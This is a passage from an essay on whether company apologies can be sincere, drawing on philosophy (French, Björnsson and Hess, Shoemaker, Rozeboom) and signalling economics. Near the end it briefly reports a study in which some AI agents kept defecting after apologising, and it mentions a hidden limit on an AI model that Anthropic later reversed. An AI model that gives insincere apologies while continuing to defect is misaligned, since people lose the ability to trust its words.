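People who hold the profit view and people who hold the individuals-and-culture view both assume that if anyone is sorry when a company apologises, it must be somebody who works there. They disagree about whether such feelings affect what the company does. Some philosophers instead think a company can have attitudes of its own, distinct both from its employees' private feelings and from a calculation of profit.

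The idea is less strange than it sounds, because most people who have worked for a large organisation have carried out a policy they disliked. Suppose a clerk thinks recycled paper is a waste of money but keeps ordering it because the company has a rule. The manager who wrote the rule may have left years ago, and nobody checks before each order whether the paper is worth the money. Anyone explaining why the company keeps buying it would have to mention the company's commitment to recycled paper. A company can also have commitments about how to treat people it has harmed.

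### French's decision structure

Peter French, an American philosopher, made an influential early case for this view in 1979. He based it on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, meaning its roles and the rules and policies that settle who may decide what on its behalf. Because of this structure, what a person does in a corporate role can also be "an act of the corporation", as French puts it in a passage quoted by LeBar (2019) in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*. A shop assistant who tells a customer "I'm so sorry" has apologised personally, but the company apologises when its board approves the same words and a spokesperson reads them out.

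French thought the structure also gives the company its own reasons. Employees who carry out a company policy act for the company's purposes, whatever they privately hope to gain. It seemed to French that a company with aims, and beliefs about how to achieve them, has what a person needs to act. He concluded that it was a moral person, whom others could rightly praise or blame. He later gave up the original version of this view and treated moral agency and moral personhood as separate questions, as Leffler recalls in *Zombies Incorporated*.

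A company may have a code of ethics that everyone ignores, so it matters which rules are really its own. French's first answer was that the staff or the senior managers must accept them. Rozeboom concludes in *Corporate Moral Credit* that this acceptance doesn't require everyone to believe in the rules. Some employees follow them only to get paid or stay out of trouble. But employees must follow the rules reliably, and at least some of the people in charge of enforcing them must penalise known violations. A code that managers break openly and without penalty is not part of how the company decides.

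### What guilt does, and whether a company can do it

*Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (Björnsson and Hess, 2017) argues that anyone who accepts that companies have beliefs and aims of their own should also accept that companies can have something like guilt. The paper identifies the features of guilt that a person needs in order to be fully responsible, and argues that something in a company could have the same features. It calls such a state a "moral equivalent" of guilt and leaves open whether it is guilt in the full sense.

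They explain the condition with Acme, an imaginary chemicals manufacturer that wants to be profitable and environmentally responsible. When its directors vote on a new product, they reason from Acme's commitments instead of their own. Directors who care deeply about rivers may vote to put profit first because Acme does. Their subordinates may also have dropped the greener proposals before the board saw them. Acme can therefore hold a position that its directors do not, and some methods of combining votes make this more likely. On this account, commitments count as a company's own only if they fit together reasonably well, respond to new information and reliably shape what employees do.

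Then a competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river, and a quick internal investigation suggests that this is true. Björnsson and Hess go through the features of guilt and describe how Acme could have each of them:

| Feature of guilt | What happens at Acme |
|---|---|
| Believing that one is to blame for something bad | The board votes to accept that Acme is responsible for the pollution |
| Attending to the fault | Acme hires a consultant to find out what went wrong |
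| Regret, anger at oneself, readiness to submit | Acme reprimands the managers behind the production line and becomes almost obsequious on other environmental matters |
| Accepting blame and bearing costs | Acme gives money to causes connected with the river and begins the expensive work of assessing the damage |
| Changing one's ways | Employees become more careful, and their colleagues tolerate or encourage it until it is normal |
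| Reacting directly, and not only for advantage | Acme apologises and compensates because it holds that this is what one does after causing harm, even at some cost |

The reprimand is the least convincing item, since a company trying to shift the blame onto a few managers would do the same. The last row matters most for the dispute with the profit view. Acme may have adopted its rule about apologising years ago to protect its image, and image may still influence the wording. But a finding that Acme is responsible is now enough to trigger the apology, without anyone having to show that apologising would be profitable. Björnsson and Hess point out that human guilt may also have evolved for strategic reasons, and that this doesn't make a guilty person's apology calculated.

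On this account, nablatheta's comparison of a company to a lawnmower fails because a company, unlike a lawnmower, can have a rule about what to do after it hurts someone and can act on it.

Björnsson and Hess allow that every employee of their fictional company, Acme, might privately think it did not pollute the river, as it is accused of doing. That makes it odd to speak of Acme feeling guilty. When consultants find that a competitor was responsible, Acme withdraws its apologies and considers how to retaliate. Acme had been mistaken, but on their account it had still been sincere.

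Björnsson and Hess answer the objection that a company feels nothing by arguing that feelings matter to responsibility because of what they do. Guilt keeps a person's attention on the wrong when other matters compete for it, and motivates them to repair the damage apart from any fear of punishment. A company can keep its attention on a wrong by giving authority to people who are good at noticing moral problems, much as it gives authority to people who are good at noticing opportunities for profit. It can create the motive to repair the damage through policies, training and culture.

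Angry people also want a wrongdoer to suffer. Björnsson and Hess doubt that suffering is strictly necessary. They add that pain matters because it is disruptive and unwelcome, and that a company trying to change its values will go through disruptive internal conflict that it wants to avoid. This reply is weaker, because an office move is also disruptive and unwelcome, and few victims would feel it made up for anything.

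They accept that many real companies lack these mechanisms or have them only partly. But a company can add them more easily than a person who lacks normal moral emotions can acquire those emotions. Public anger at a company may therefore be worthwhile even when the company has no conscience yet.

### Whether the feeling can be left out

Critics reject different steps of this argument. Leffler denies that companies have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. A company may contain structures that work like beliefs, but Leffler holds that a real mental state must be one its owner could experience. A company experiences nothing, so Leffler compares it to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions just like a person but has no inner experience.

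Leffler argues for this from how we may treat companies. We owe a certain kind of moral concern to anyone with a mind like ours, and we do not owe it to companies, so companies do not have minds like ours. Suppose a president has to settle a wage dispute, and siding with the workers would satisfy their desires exactly as much as siding with the companies would satisfy theirs, with no other important consequences. It seems obvious that the workers' desires should count for more. Similarly, a government may shut down a coal company that pollutes heavily and spreads misinformation about the climate, but it would be monstrous to kill a person who had done the same damage by driving a gas-guzzling car.

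Most people will share these intuitions, but they are mainly a problem for philosophers who think companies have minds and moral status like ours. Björnsson and Hess claim only that companies have equivalents of mental states, and deny that their argument commits them to giving a company's interests moral weight. Leffler says that the zombie argument mostly leaves open whether a company could have the abilities that praise and blame require, though real companies may well lack them. Leffler still sees a use in blaming companies. Parents sometimes tell a small child that it is responsible for eating a sweet it could not resist, because they hope it will do better next time, and Leffler thinks we can bluff companies in the same way.

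Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, grants that companies can make their own decisions and even have an equivalent of guilt, but he thinks something important is lost when the feeling of guilt is missing. He was living in New Orleans at the time of the BP oil spill and recalls that people struggled to find a target for their anger. Many boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold these years earlier, so the boycott hurt independent owners.

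Some of that anger could be directed at executives, but Shoemaker focuses on cases where a company has done wrong and no individual is to blame. He thinks anger at the company is misplaced in these cases because in being angry we demand remorse, which he defines as the painful recognition of what one did from the victim's point of view. A company can pay compensation and change its policies, but it cannot take a victim's point of view. We can still disapprove of its decisions and protest against them, because in protesting we demand only a change in conduct. In Shoemaker's terms, companies are answerable, since we can ask them for their reasons, but not accountable in the way that angry blame requires.

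Björnsson put an objection to Shoemaker in private correspondence. Suppose BP wrote to its critics and showed that it understood their outrage, ran an inquiry with independent experts, did all it reasonably could to repair the damage, and met regularly to consider what it should have done differently. If BP was not doing this merely to get rid of the critics, Björnsson finds it hard to see what would be missing. Shoemaker answers that such acts are signs of remorse in people, but that in a company there is nothing behind them. If he later began to doubt that BP had meant its apology, there would be no further fact to discover.

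That seems too strong. He might discover that the meetings had never taken place, or that a memo had described the inquiry as a way of waiting until the newspapers lost interest. Most people would say he had found out that BP didn't mean it. Shoemaker partly concedes this at the end of his article. Perhaps, he suggests, remorse matters because it is how humans show sincerity, and a company could show sincerity in another way. It could set up a response in advance that begins automatically whenever it does wrong and costs enough in the short term to convince people. He thinks companies would have to do far more than they do now, but those that did might become accountable to some extent.

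LeBar agrees with Shoemaker that the feeling matters, but thinks a company's executives can supply it. His example is an apology to James Murphy, an American prisoner of war who had to work in a Mitsubishi copper mine in 1944 and 1945. The prisoners had two hours of heating a day, and many died of pneumonia. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador apologised to many people at once, including prisoners of war, and Murphy was among those who turned their backs and left the room. In 2015 he accepted Mitsubishi's invitation to a private meeting in Los Angeles, where seven executives apologised for specific mistreatment, including the lack of food and medical care, and bowed to him. One spoke of "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being". Murphy said afterwards that he had not expected so much feeling.

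LeBar doubts that any procedure could have done for Murphy what this visible sorrow did. Yet the executives were not simply expressing personal guilt, because the mistreatment happened long before they joined the company. LeBar borrows a suggestion from French and proposes that a company's decision structure can turn the feelings of appointed people into the company's feelings, as it turns their acts into the company's acts.

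He offers this only as a suggestion. One problem is that a company could choose its most tender-hearted executives to feel on its behalf, and their sorrow would tell outsiders little about everyone else in the company. Mitsubishi also limited its risk by agreeing to apologise only once it could be sure that Murphy would accept, though the remorse in the room may have been entirely real.

### Sincerity without feelings

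*Corporate Sincerity* (Rozeboom, 2025) avoids much of this dispute by asking whether the company's stated values have any effect. On this account, a company is sincere when it says or does something that it means others to understand as expressing certain values, and those values, through their role in its practical decisions, guide what it says or does.

People already argue about companies in roughly these terms, and their arguments don't depend on whether a company can feel anything. The American company Hobby Lobby asked, on religious grounds, to be exempt from helping to pay for certain contraceptives for its employees. Doubters pointed out that it had spent nearly a decade smuggling historical artefacts from Iraq, which conflicts with the Biblical principle against theft. Defenders pointed to its donations to religious charities and its Sunday closing. Starbucks faces similar questions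 about its support for LGBTQ people. It lobbied for a law protecting same-sex marriage, but critics accuse it of neglecting the needs of its part-time LGBTQ employees.

In earlier work on moral credit, Rozeboom argues that to deserve trust and gratitude for doing the right thing, a company must act out of direct concern for the people affected, though profit can also be a motive. In Rozeboom's comparison of two individuals, Carey helps people because she cares about them. Charity doesn't particularly care about the people she helps, but enjoys helping in the way others enjoy baking bread. Charity deserves some credit, but less, because it is partly an accident that what she enjoys is good for other people. If helping someone properly meant leaving them alone, she might not do it.

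A company has direct concern for the people it affects if its procedures give them weight in its decisions, whether or not they matter to its other aims. For instance, a procedure might require the company to ask contractors about any policy that affects their private lives, and to have very strong reasons for ignoring their answers. According to Rozeboom, this is direct concern even if the executives who introduced the procedure only wanted to reduce staff turnover, as long as the procedure has become established.

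Rozeboom criticises Björnsson and Hess for not explaining why the features of guilt needed for rational agency should be enough for blame. The criticism is not quite fair, because by a moral equivalent of guilt they mean something with whatever features full moral responsibility requires. But Rozeboom gives a clearer reason for leaving feelings out. We depend on companies, so we want them to take us into account reliably and for our own sake, and we usually value feelings as a sign that someone will.

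### Testing one apology

Suppose a company makes home blood-pressure monitors. In March its engineers discover that one model reads too low in cold rooms, and the company says nothing. In August a newspaper reports the fault. The next day the company writes: "We should have told you. Anyone who relies on our readings has a right to know when they may be wrong." It offers free replacements to all 60,000 owners.

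The apology clearly expresses a value, the customers' right to know. Five months of silence suggest that this value had not been guiding the company, although it may have begun to in August. Rozeboom's work on credit suggests asking which procedures led to an action and which ones ensured that the company completed it. Perhaps the safety team already had a rule requiring it to warn customers within thirty days, a sales director overruled it in April, and the team used the newspaper report to get the warning out. In that case the value had some influence in the company, but not enough to prevent the delay. But if the press office adapted an old statement overnight and the safety team first saw the apology in the newspaper, the value probably had nothing to do with it.

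How the company handles the replacements is further evidence. If only 20,000 owners respond, a company that wanted the story to end could stop there, but one that cared about the readings would look for the other 40,000, perhaps through pharmacies, even though no journalist was checking.

If emails showed that the finance director supported the replacements because lawsuits would cost more, that would not count against the company, as long as the customers' right to know also guided the decision. But mixed motives make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company is sorry, because fear of lawsuits alone might have led to the same offer.

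The most useful evidence of the company's sincerity may come a year later, when its engineers find a fault in another model that nobody outside has noticed. Warning customers would cost $300,000. The company's lawyers estimate a 10% chance that the fault will be discovered, which would cost $2 million, so staying silent has an expected cost of only $200,000. If the company warns its customers anyway, that is stronger evidence than a tearful press conference.

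An apology can also be sincere but earn little credit. If the company had instead written, "We are ashamed to have fallen below our own standards of accuracy", and its engineers really were obsessed with accuracy, it would resemble Charity. Accuracy would guide the company, but the customers would matter only because they happened to own the inaccurate monitors.

If the company wrote its thirty-day rule only in September, the rule cannot have guided the August apology, but it can still guide what the company does next. Rozeboom compares companies that become considerate under threat of legal punishment with children whose parents teach them respect by threatening to punish them. The respect is genuine if it no longer depends on the threat. So a company may make an empty apology and later come to act on it.

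A defender of the profit view will say that the company will drop the rule as soon as it becomes too expensive. Rozeboom answers that the company's motives would then have changed, which doesn't show that its earlier motives were bad. This protects the credit the company has already earned, but it does little to reassure customers who depend on the rule. They would want to know who could abolish it and whether the company would have to tell them.

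Nearly all these philosophers would agree with supporters of the profit view that a company has no feelings of its own. This means a company cannot be sorry as a person is, but the values in its apology could still affect its conduct. To show that they don't, a defender of the profit view needs evidence that the company acts on those values only when doing so is profitable. This may be true of most companies, but outsiders have to check each company's record to find out.

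Even if observers cannot tell whether anyone at Anthropic was ashamed in June, they can watch whether the company discloses limits that nobody has complained about, including any it builds in during training.

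## What an apology by a profit-seeking company can reveal

People usually have to judge an apology on the day they read it, long before they can see whether the company has changed. Even an apology made for profit could tell them something about the company, because apologising may be profitable for some companies but not for others. If so, an apology is evidence about which kind of company made it, even if nobody at either kind was sorry.

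### How far an apology should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change an estimate. Suppose 100 companies have just let their customers down. Half are careful enough to make another failure unlikely and half are careless, but outsiders cannot tell which are which. If 90% of each kind apologise, 45 apologies will come from careful companies and 45 from careless ones, so a customer who receives one should still think there is a 50% chance that the company is careful. But if 80% of the careful companies and only 20% of the careless ones apologise, 40 apologies will come from careful companies and 10 from careless ones, so an apology should raise the customer's estimate to 80%.

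The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds of "careful" after the apology = odds before it × (share of careful companies that apologise ÷ share of careless companies that apologise)

Even odds multiplied by 80/20 give 4 to 1, or 80%. If only 8% of careful companies and 2% of careless ones apologised, each apology would be just as informative, though apologies would be much rarer. The effect of an apology also depends on what people believed beforehand, and is largest for those who were unsure. A customer who began by thinking there was a 10% chance that the company was careful should end up at about 31%, and one who began at 95% should end up at nearly 99%.

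When nearly every company apologises, people can learn more from a refusal than from an apology. If 99% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones apologise, an apology raises the chance that a company is careful only from 50% to 52%, but the lack of one lowers it to 9%. *Business Apologies and the Ethics and Narrative of Trust* (Lacetera, 2017) gives examples of companies that made a point of not apologising. When critics accused Goldman Sachs of betting against securities it had sold to its own clients, chief executive Lloyd Blankfein replied that this is how financial markets work and that investors should know it. A client might learn more about the bank from that answer than from an apology.

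Nobody knows what percentage of careful or careless companies apologise. Lacetera proposed using software to collect and classify business apologies through history, because there were hardly any systematic studies of them in 2017. Without such counts, people have to work out from companies' incentives whether careful and careless ones are likely to apologise at different rates.

### Ho's model of an apology

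*Apologies as Signals*, by the economist Benjamin Ho (2012), set out a general theory of when apologies restore trust. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, by Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), applied the theory to a company and its customer, then tested it on Uber passengers.

In this version a company is either good or bad, and the customer doesn't know which. A good company gives better service on average, either because it cares about its customers or because it finds good work easier. Any single result also depends on luck, so if a taxi arrives 20 minutes late, the passenger cannot tell whether the company planned badly or the traffic was unusual. The company then decides whether to apologise, which costs it something. The passenger revises their opinion, compares the company with an alternative such as a rival or the bus, and stays or leaves.

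Let *b*₁ be the passenger's estimate that the company is good after an apology, and *b*₀ the estimate after silence. *F*(*b*) is the chance that a passenger with estimate *b* stays, π is the profit from one who stays, and κ is the cost of apologising. The company apologises if

π × [*F*(*b*₁) − *F*(*b*₀)] > κ.

Suppose a company makes $40 in profit from each passenger who stays, and a passenger's chance of staying equals their confidence that the company is good. If passengers would be 80% sure after an apology and 20% sure after silence, the apology is worth $40 × 0.6, or $24 a passenger. The company will apologise if doing so costs less than that.

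The passengers' estimates depend on how often each kind of company apologises, and the companies' decisions depend on those estimates. If apologising costs almost nothing, both kinds of company do it and passengers learn nothing from an apology. Companies may still keep apologising after passengers have stopped believing them, because passengers would take silence as a bad sign.

An apology can distinguish good companies from bad ones only if their situations differ. In Ho's model, good companies may gain more from keeping the customer, lose less by apologising, or fail in different circumstances.

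Halperin and colleagues think that in a continuing relationship, good and bad companies most likely differ in how much they gain from keeping a customer. Customers eventually notice that a bad company is bad, so it cannot expect to keep them for long. For example, two companies might each have customers worth $3 million a year. The careful company would keep them for five more years, worth $15 million, while the careless one would let them down again and lose them after two years, worth $6 million. If a convincing apology with compensation costs $10 million, the careful company gains $5 million by apologising. The careless one would lose $4 million, so it says nothing. Both companies care only about profit, but customers who know these figures can tell from the apology which one they are dealing with.

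The result depends on the cost:

| Cost of the apology | Careful company | Careless company | What customers learn from an apology or silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | Apologises | Apologises | Nothing |
| $10 million | Apologises | Stays silent | Which company is careful |
| $20 million | Stays silent | Stays silent | Nothing |

The apology becomes uninformative when both companies face the same incentives. Wanting profit does not by itself make their incentives the same, but a change in circumstances can. Suppose the careless company is about to be sold to a buyer who will judge it by how many customers it has. Keeping them until the sale might now be worth $12 million, so it too will pay $10 million for an apology. A coming sale of shares could have the same effect, which is one reason to be cautious about apologies made shortly before one, including Anthropic's in June.

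Biologists and philosophers use similar reasoning to explain how apology could have evolved among people. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, explains that models of repeated cooperation suggest apology survives only if it requires a sacrifice, is hard to fake, or both. Otherwise cheats can say sorry, exploit whoever forgives them, and say sorry again. In O'Connor's example game, two people who cooperate get 2 points each per round, and someone who cheats a cooperator gets 3. Suppose the group shuns anyone who has cheated, but lets them back in if they apologise and lose 5 points. Someone who means to cooperate stays long enough to make up the loss, which happens within three rounds, and gains from then on. Someone who means to cheat again gets 3 points once before being shunned again, and ends up 2 points worse off.

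A promise can help customers tell careful companies from careless ones because it costs a careful company less on average, even when both would gain equally from keeping the customer. Halperin and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the customer forgives a company that apologises but leaves at once if it fails again, and judges a company that does not apologise on its performance alone. Suppose that failing after such an apology would cost a company $20 million more than failing without one. If a careful company has a 10% chance of failing again and a careless one a 60% chance, the promise costs the careful company $2 million on average and the careless company $12 million. If forgiveness is worth $8 million to each, only the careful company will promise. An apology that costs nothing when it is made can therefore be informative, provided that customers remember it.

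Companies may also fail in different circumstances. Imagine two airlines that sometimes lose luggage. Storms cause 80% of the careful airline's losses and 20% of the careless one's, and bad handling causes the rest. Passengers cannot see the cause. Both airlines think it safe to apologise after a storm, but fear that apologising after bad handling would help passengers sue. The careful airline will then apologise for 80% of its losses and the careless one for 20%, the same figures as in the first example of Bayes' rule.

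Halperin and colleagues also predict that apologies work worst after moderately bad failures. They reason that a slight delay can happen to anyone and a very long one probably comes from weather or traffic, so customers are surest that the company is to blame for delays in between. The Uber data roughly fit this prediction, but the prediction does not follow from the two bell curves the paper assumes, which have different averages and the same spread. If a good company's taxis were 5 minutes late on average and a bad company's 15, each with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the odds that the company was bad would be about 1.6 to 1 after a 15-minute delay and 20 to 1 after a 40-minute delay, and would keep rising with every extra minute. To get the prediction, one must also assume that extreme delays mostly come from events, such as a closed road, that affect both companies alike.

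The model does not explain why a company is good. The careful company in the $10 million example may have kind managers or better software. The difference need not matter to customers who want to know whether the company will let them down again, but it means the apology reveals very little about whether anyone is sorry.

### Cheap words and costly ones

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and that nobody can check. It can still be informative, but Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982, according to the summary in *The Confidence Game* (2026), that it conveys less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge, and eventually nothing. When an electricity company says that the power will be back by six, customers can usually believe it, because an accurate estimate also reduces calls to the company. They have less reason to believe that it cares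 deeply about every household, because the company would want them to think so whether or not it was true.

An apology can reveal more than shared interests only if the speaker gives something up by making it. In a VoxEU column, Ho compares several ways of doing this. A gift costs money, a promise never to do it again holds the speaker to a higher standard, and an admission of incompetence loses the speaker some of their reputation. Saying "It wasn't my fault" gives up the least and usually works worst. Lacetera adds that a company's apology may bring more scrutiny as well as lawsuits, because people may ask what else the company is hiding. Later victims can also cite the apology as a precedent.

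Ho also argues that the public jeering that often follows an apology is useful, because without it apologising would be too easy. This is true up to a point, but critics who mock good and bad apologies equally may make apologising so unpleasant that even careful companies prefer to say nothing, as in the last row of the table.

The same table shows how apology laws can make doctors' apologies more informative by lowering their cost. When Ho wrote, 36 American states had passed laws encouraging doctors to apologise. These laws generally stop patients from using the apology as evidence in court. If fear of lawsuits was keeping both careful and careless doctors silent, a law that lowered the cost of apologising from $20 million to $10 million, in the figures above, would make apologies informative for the first time. A law that lowered it to $4 million would make them uninformative again. Ho's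 research with Elaine Liu found fewer malpractice claims after states passed the laws, which suggests that the old cost had been too high for many doctors.

O'Connor reports that if expressions of guilt are even slightly trustworthy, apology can evolve with less sacrifice by the apologiser. This may be why executives can achieve more by meeting the people their company harmed, as Mitsubishi's did with James Murphy, than by sending a cheque with a printed letter.

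Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts the costs by whether the sender pays now or later, and whether the amount depends on keeping its word. Quek studies threats and promises between states, but the distinctions apply equally well to companies:

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Example after an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Cash for the customers it harmed |
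| Reducible | Now, but it can recover some by keeping its word | A deposit that a trustee returns after three years without another fault |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | An outside inspection every year |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A contract that pays customers for every breach |

Cash is good evidence that the company can afford to pay and thinks its customers are worth the money, but it does nothing to stop the company from repeating the fault. Annual inspections are more closely connected with future conduct, but the company may cancel them after the first year. Quek points out that such instalments can need tied hands to support them, such as a contract with the inspectors that is expensive to end. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the same four kinds of cost to AI, and counts a developer's public commitment to test its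 models as a way of tying its hands.

### What a reversal reveals

A company that reverses a policy has usually found that keeping it costs more than it is worth. Suppose a bank introduces a monthly fee on small accounts that would bring in $30 million a year, but withdraws it because angry customers are closing other accounts, which costs the bank $50 million a year. Outsiders who can roughly estimate that loss now know that the fee was worth less than $50 million a year to the bank. If the bank had kept the fee, they would know that it was worth more. Someone who has seen a company reverse one policy and refuse to reverse another, as Anthropic did in 2026, can begin to compare how much different policies matter to it.

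How much the reversal reveals about the bank's concern for its customers depends on how strong the pressure was. A second bank might make the same $30 million from the fee but count the hardship to its poorer customers as a cost of $12 million, because its managers care or because its rules require it. The fee is then worth only $18 million to this bank. Both banks keep the fee if the anger costs them less than $18 million, and both withdraw it if the anger costs more than $30 million. Between those amounts, only the considerate bank withdraws it. Giving way to mild pressure is therefore better evidence of concern for customers than giving way to overwhelming pressure, which either bank would do.

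Likewise, the speed of a reversal reveals more about a company's values when the damage grows slowly. If the damage grows by $5 million a week, the considerate bank will withdraw the fee in the fourth week and the other bank in the seventh, but if all the damage arrives overnight, both will withdraw it the next morning. The objections to the hidden limit on Fable 5 came within hours, so Anthropic's quick reversal is weaker evidence about its values than it would have been if criticism had grown slowly. It may still show that the company can decide quickly, which Mowshowitz had good reason to praise.

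Once the bank has withdrawn the fee, the pressure will probably fall. If customers' attention fades until the fee would cost only $20 million a year in lost business, the considerate bank will still leave it withdrawn, but the inconsiderate bank will bring it back, perhaps under a new name. Neither bank's priorities will have changed since the first reversal. People who took the inconsiderate bank's reversal as a change of heart will feel cheated, although it showed only how much anger the bank would tolerate.

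Some reversals come from a change of mind. The bank may have believed that almost nobody who paid the fee was poor, and learned from the complaints that 40% were. In the first week, outsiders can't distinguish this from giving way to pressure. But a bank that has learned this about its customers has a reason to reconsider other charges on the same people, including those nobody has complained about.

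A company can also plan a reversal in advance. A bank that wants a $5 fee might announce $8, apologise for misjudging the mood and then settle for $5. Outsiders can guard against this by asking what the company would probably have chosen if nobody had objected, and how far the final policy falls short of that.

A company can make a reversal more dependable by giving up the option of going back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how a powerful state could reassure its adversaries, distinguishes costly signals from steps that make the feared act difficult or impossible. The bank could write into every customer's contract that the account will stay free for ten years. An online shop that apologises for selling customers' addresses could delete the addresses. These steps are commitments as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines them, because they make going back either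 impossible or costly. Unlike an ordinary reversal, they prevent the company from responding if circumstances really do change. Companies are therefore reluctant to take them, and the few that do are easier to believe.

### Four tests

The model and the bank lead to four questions about an apology or a reversal. For each, it matters whether a careless company, or one interested only in profit, would have acted differently.

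**Did the company act before anyone exposed it?** As in the case of the blood-pressure monitors, a company that seeks only profit will stay silent about a hidden fault unless exposure is likely enough to make confessing cheaper than silence. An early confession is therefore strong evidence that the company cares about more than profit if exposure was unlikely, but almost no evidence if a journalist had already called for comment. Outsiders often cannot tell how likely exposure was. A company may also admit one fault to draw attention away from a worse one, as Lacetera warns.

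Even so, early disclosure can be informative. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that American companies that voluntarily reported their own breaches of regulations and committed to policing their own operations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. The companies had a selfish reason to report, because regulators rewarded them with less scrutiny, but their reports still helped to identify companies that would do better. An earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records and none among those with more troubled histories. Perhaps some of the latter only wanted less scrutiny, but whatever the reason, a voluntary report deserves less trust when it comes from a company that has often broken the rules.

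**Did it cost more than was needed to end the criticism?** In the example of the two companies, a $4 million refund might have been enough to stop customers complaining. The careful company spends $10 million because the careless one could also have afforded $4 million. Spending more than necessary therefore helps to separate careful companies from careless ones, but it can be a profitable investment in reputation. Only a company that knowingly spent more than $15 million, the most its customers were worth to it, would show that it cared about something besides profit.

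In 1982 someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by Johnson & Johnson, and people died. Lacetera writes that James Burke, the company's chairman, took personal responsibility although the company had not done the tampering, and oversaw a recall that cost $100 million. This may also have been good business, because the brand was valuable and the deaths were public. Outsiders cannot tell from the cost alone whether responsibility or profit mattered more to Burke.

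An expense that outsiders cannot verify does not help them tell careful companies from careless ones. If a company announces that it has spent $10 million on retraining staff, and only its accountants could know whether it has, a careless company can make the same announcement without spending anything. Refunds are easy to check because customers can compare what they received. An inquiry is harder to check, unless the company lets independent people run it and publishes what they find. The company will also be tempted to do well on whatever outsiders can see and neglect the rest. For example, a shop that promises to answer complaints within a day can keep its promise by sending a standard letter. Checks are more useful if the company does not choose them and cannot predict them exactly.

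A careless company has most reason to behave well in the weeks after an apology, when people are watching, so good behaviour is more informative if it continues after they stop, as long as continuing still takes effort or money. Keeping a warning notice that is already built into software, for example, may be less trouble than removing it. Repeated apologies for the same thing are a bad sign. Uber apologised for raising its prices automatically during a siege in Sydney in 2014, and apologised for doing so again after a terrorist attack in London in 2017. Lacetera points out that such pricing is legal and brings out more drivers when they are scarce. Uber may therefore never have thought it wrong, but in that case its customers had reason to expect it to happen again.

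How long the new conduct lasts is also the best way to separate the three views of companies. If it ends when customers lose interest, even though the same managers are still in charge, the profit view explains this most simply. If it outlasts customers' interest but ends when a particular chief executive leaves, while the market stays the same, it probably depended on that person, as the individuals-and-culture view would suggest. If it survives both changes, although it still costs money and brings in no customers, the company may have made the rule its own, as the company-as-agent view would suggest. But a company whose culture leads it to keep hiring similar people could behave the same way, so this last case would not decide between the individuals-and-culture and company-as-agent views.

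A company can pass several tests for a single reason. Treating the results as independent evidence, and multiplying the odds for each under Bayes' rule, would then exaggerate how much outsiders had learned. If, in the month before it sells its shares, a company confesses early, pays generously and invites inspectors, a wish to impress investors could explain all three. That wish would less easily explain conduct that continues five years after the sale.

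## What studies of apologies have found

Most research on apologies measures how people react to them. Researchers have watched strangers forgive or punish one another in laboratory games, and have tracked customers' reactions, newspaper coverage and share prices after failures at real companies. These reactions help to explain why companies apologise, but customers can forgive a company that later repeats the failure, and few studies check what companies did afterwards.

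### Who apologises in the laboratory

Ho tested the idea that apologies work as signals with a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another, the money grows, and the second player decides how much to return. Players could apologise at the end of a round, and Ho measured forgiveness by how much they were given in the next one. In theory, an apology works because it costs something, but *On the Acceptance of Apologies* (Fischbacher and Utikal, 2010) reports that the cost made no difference to forgiveness in Ho's game. Cost did seem to matter in an experiment by Ohtsubo and Watanabe, where people who received a costly apology refrained from sending a complaint. When people only read about an imaginary offence, a costly apology makes them more forgiving even if the offence was malicious, though it has a larger effect on how sincere the apology seems.

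Fischbacher and Utikal, economists in Konstanz, wanted to know who apologises and why. In their game, player A answers an easy multiple-choice question, such as which city is the capital of Japan. A correct answer costs A 40 points and gives player B 120. B then gets a question on the same terms, so each gains 80 points if both answer correctly. If A answered correctly, B can cheat by pretending not to know the answer, which leaves B with a gain of 120 points and A with a loss of 40. A can't be sure whether B cheated, because players solved only about 85% of their partners' questions. B can then write any message to A, and A can pay a small amount to take points away from B.

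More than 300 people played ten rounds each, with a new partner every time. In some sessions A could not punish B, in others B lost 5 points for sending a message, and in others B could not send messages. The last version had no quiz. Players decided whether to give up 40 points for their partner, so any refusal was clearly deliberate.

An apology was the most common message after a wrong answer, even when players lost points by apologising. But players apologised mainly when they feared punishment and when their partner could not easily tell whether the wrong answer was deliberate. If it might have been a mistake, partners punished those who apologised less often than those who stayed silent. When partners punished, an apology did not make the punishment lighter. After a plainly deliberate refusal, apologising led to much more punishment than saying nothing.

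Fischbacher and Utikal call the victims naive for trusting that an apology was more than an attempt to avoid punishment. When a question is easy, an apology may be only weak evidence of an honest mistake. Suppose 100 players try to answer correctly and 100 cheat. About 15 of the honest players and all 100 cheats answer wrongly, so 13% of the wrong answers are honest mistakes. If all 15 of those honest players apologise and so do 60 of the cheats, only 20% of the apologies come from honest players.

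The wording of an apology may reveal more than this suggests. Utikal (2013) compared honest and fake apologies in an experiment and found that even an honest apology is hard for some people to make, and a fake one is harder. Fake apologies were rarer and worded differently, and the people who received them forgave less often. These differences may not help readers of company statements, because the people writing fake apologies in the experiment knew they were fake. A company can give the task to a press officer who had no part in the decision and may sincerely believe that it was an honest mistake.

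Laboratory studies seldom test whether people who apologise go on to behave better. *From Apology to Action* (2026) did, but with AI agents instead of people. After apologising, some agents cooperated and others kept defecting. A second experiment let agents take on some of their opponent's penalty points, to distinguish apologies backed by a sacrifice from words alone. These results are not evidence of how companies behave, but someone could study companies the same way, by recording each apology and what the company does next.

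### Late riders and five-dollar coupons

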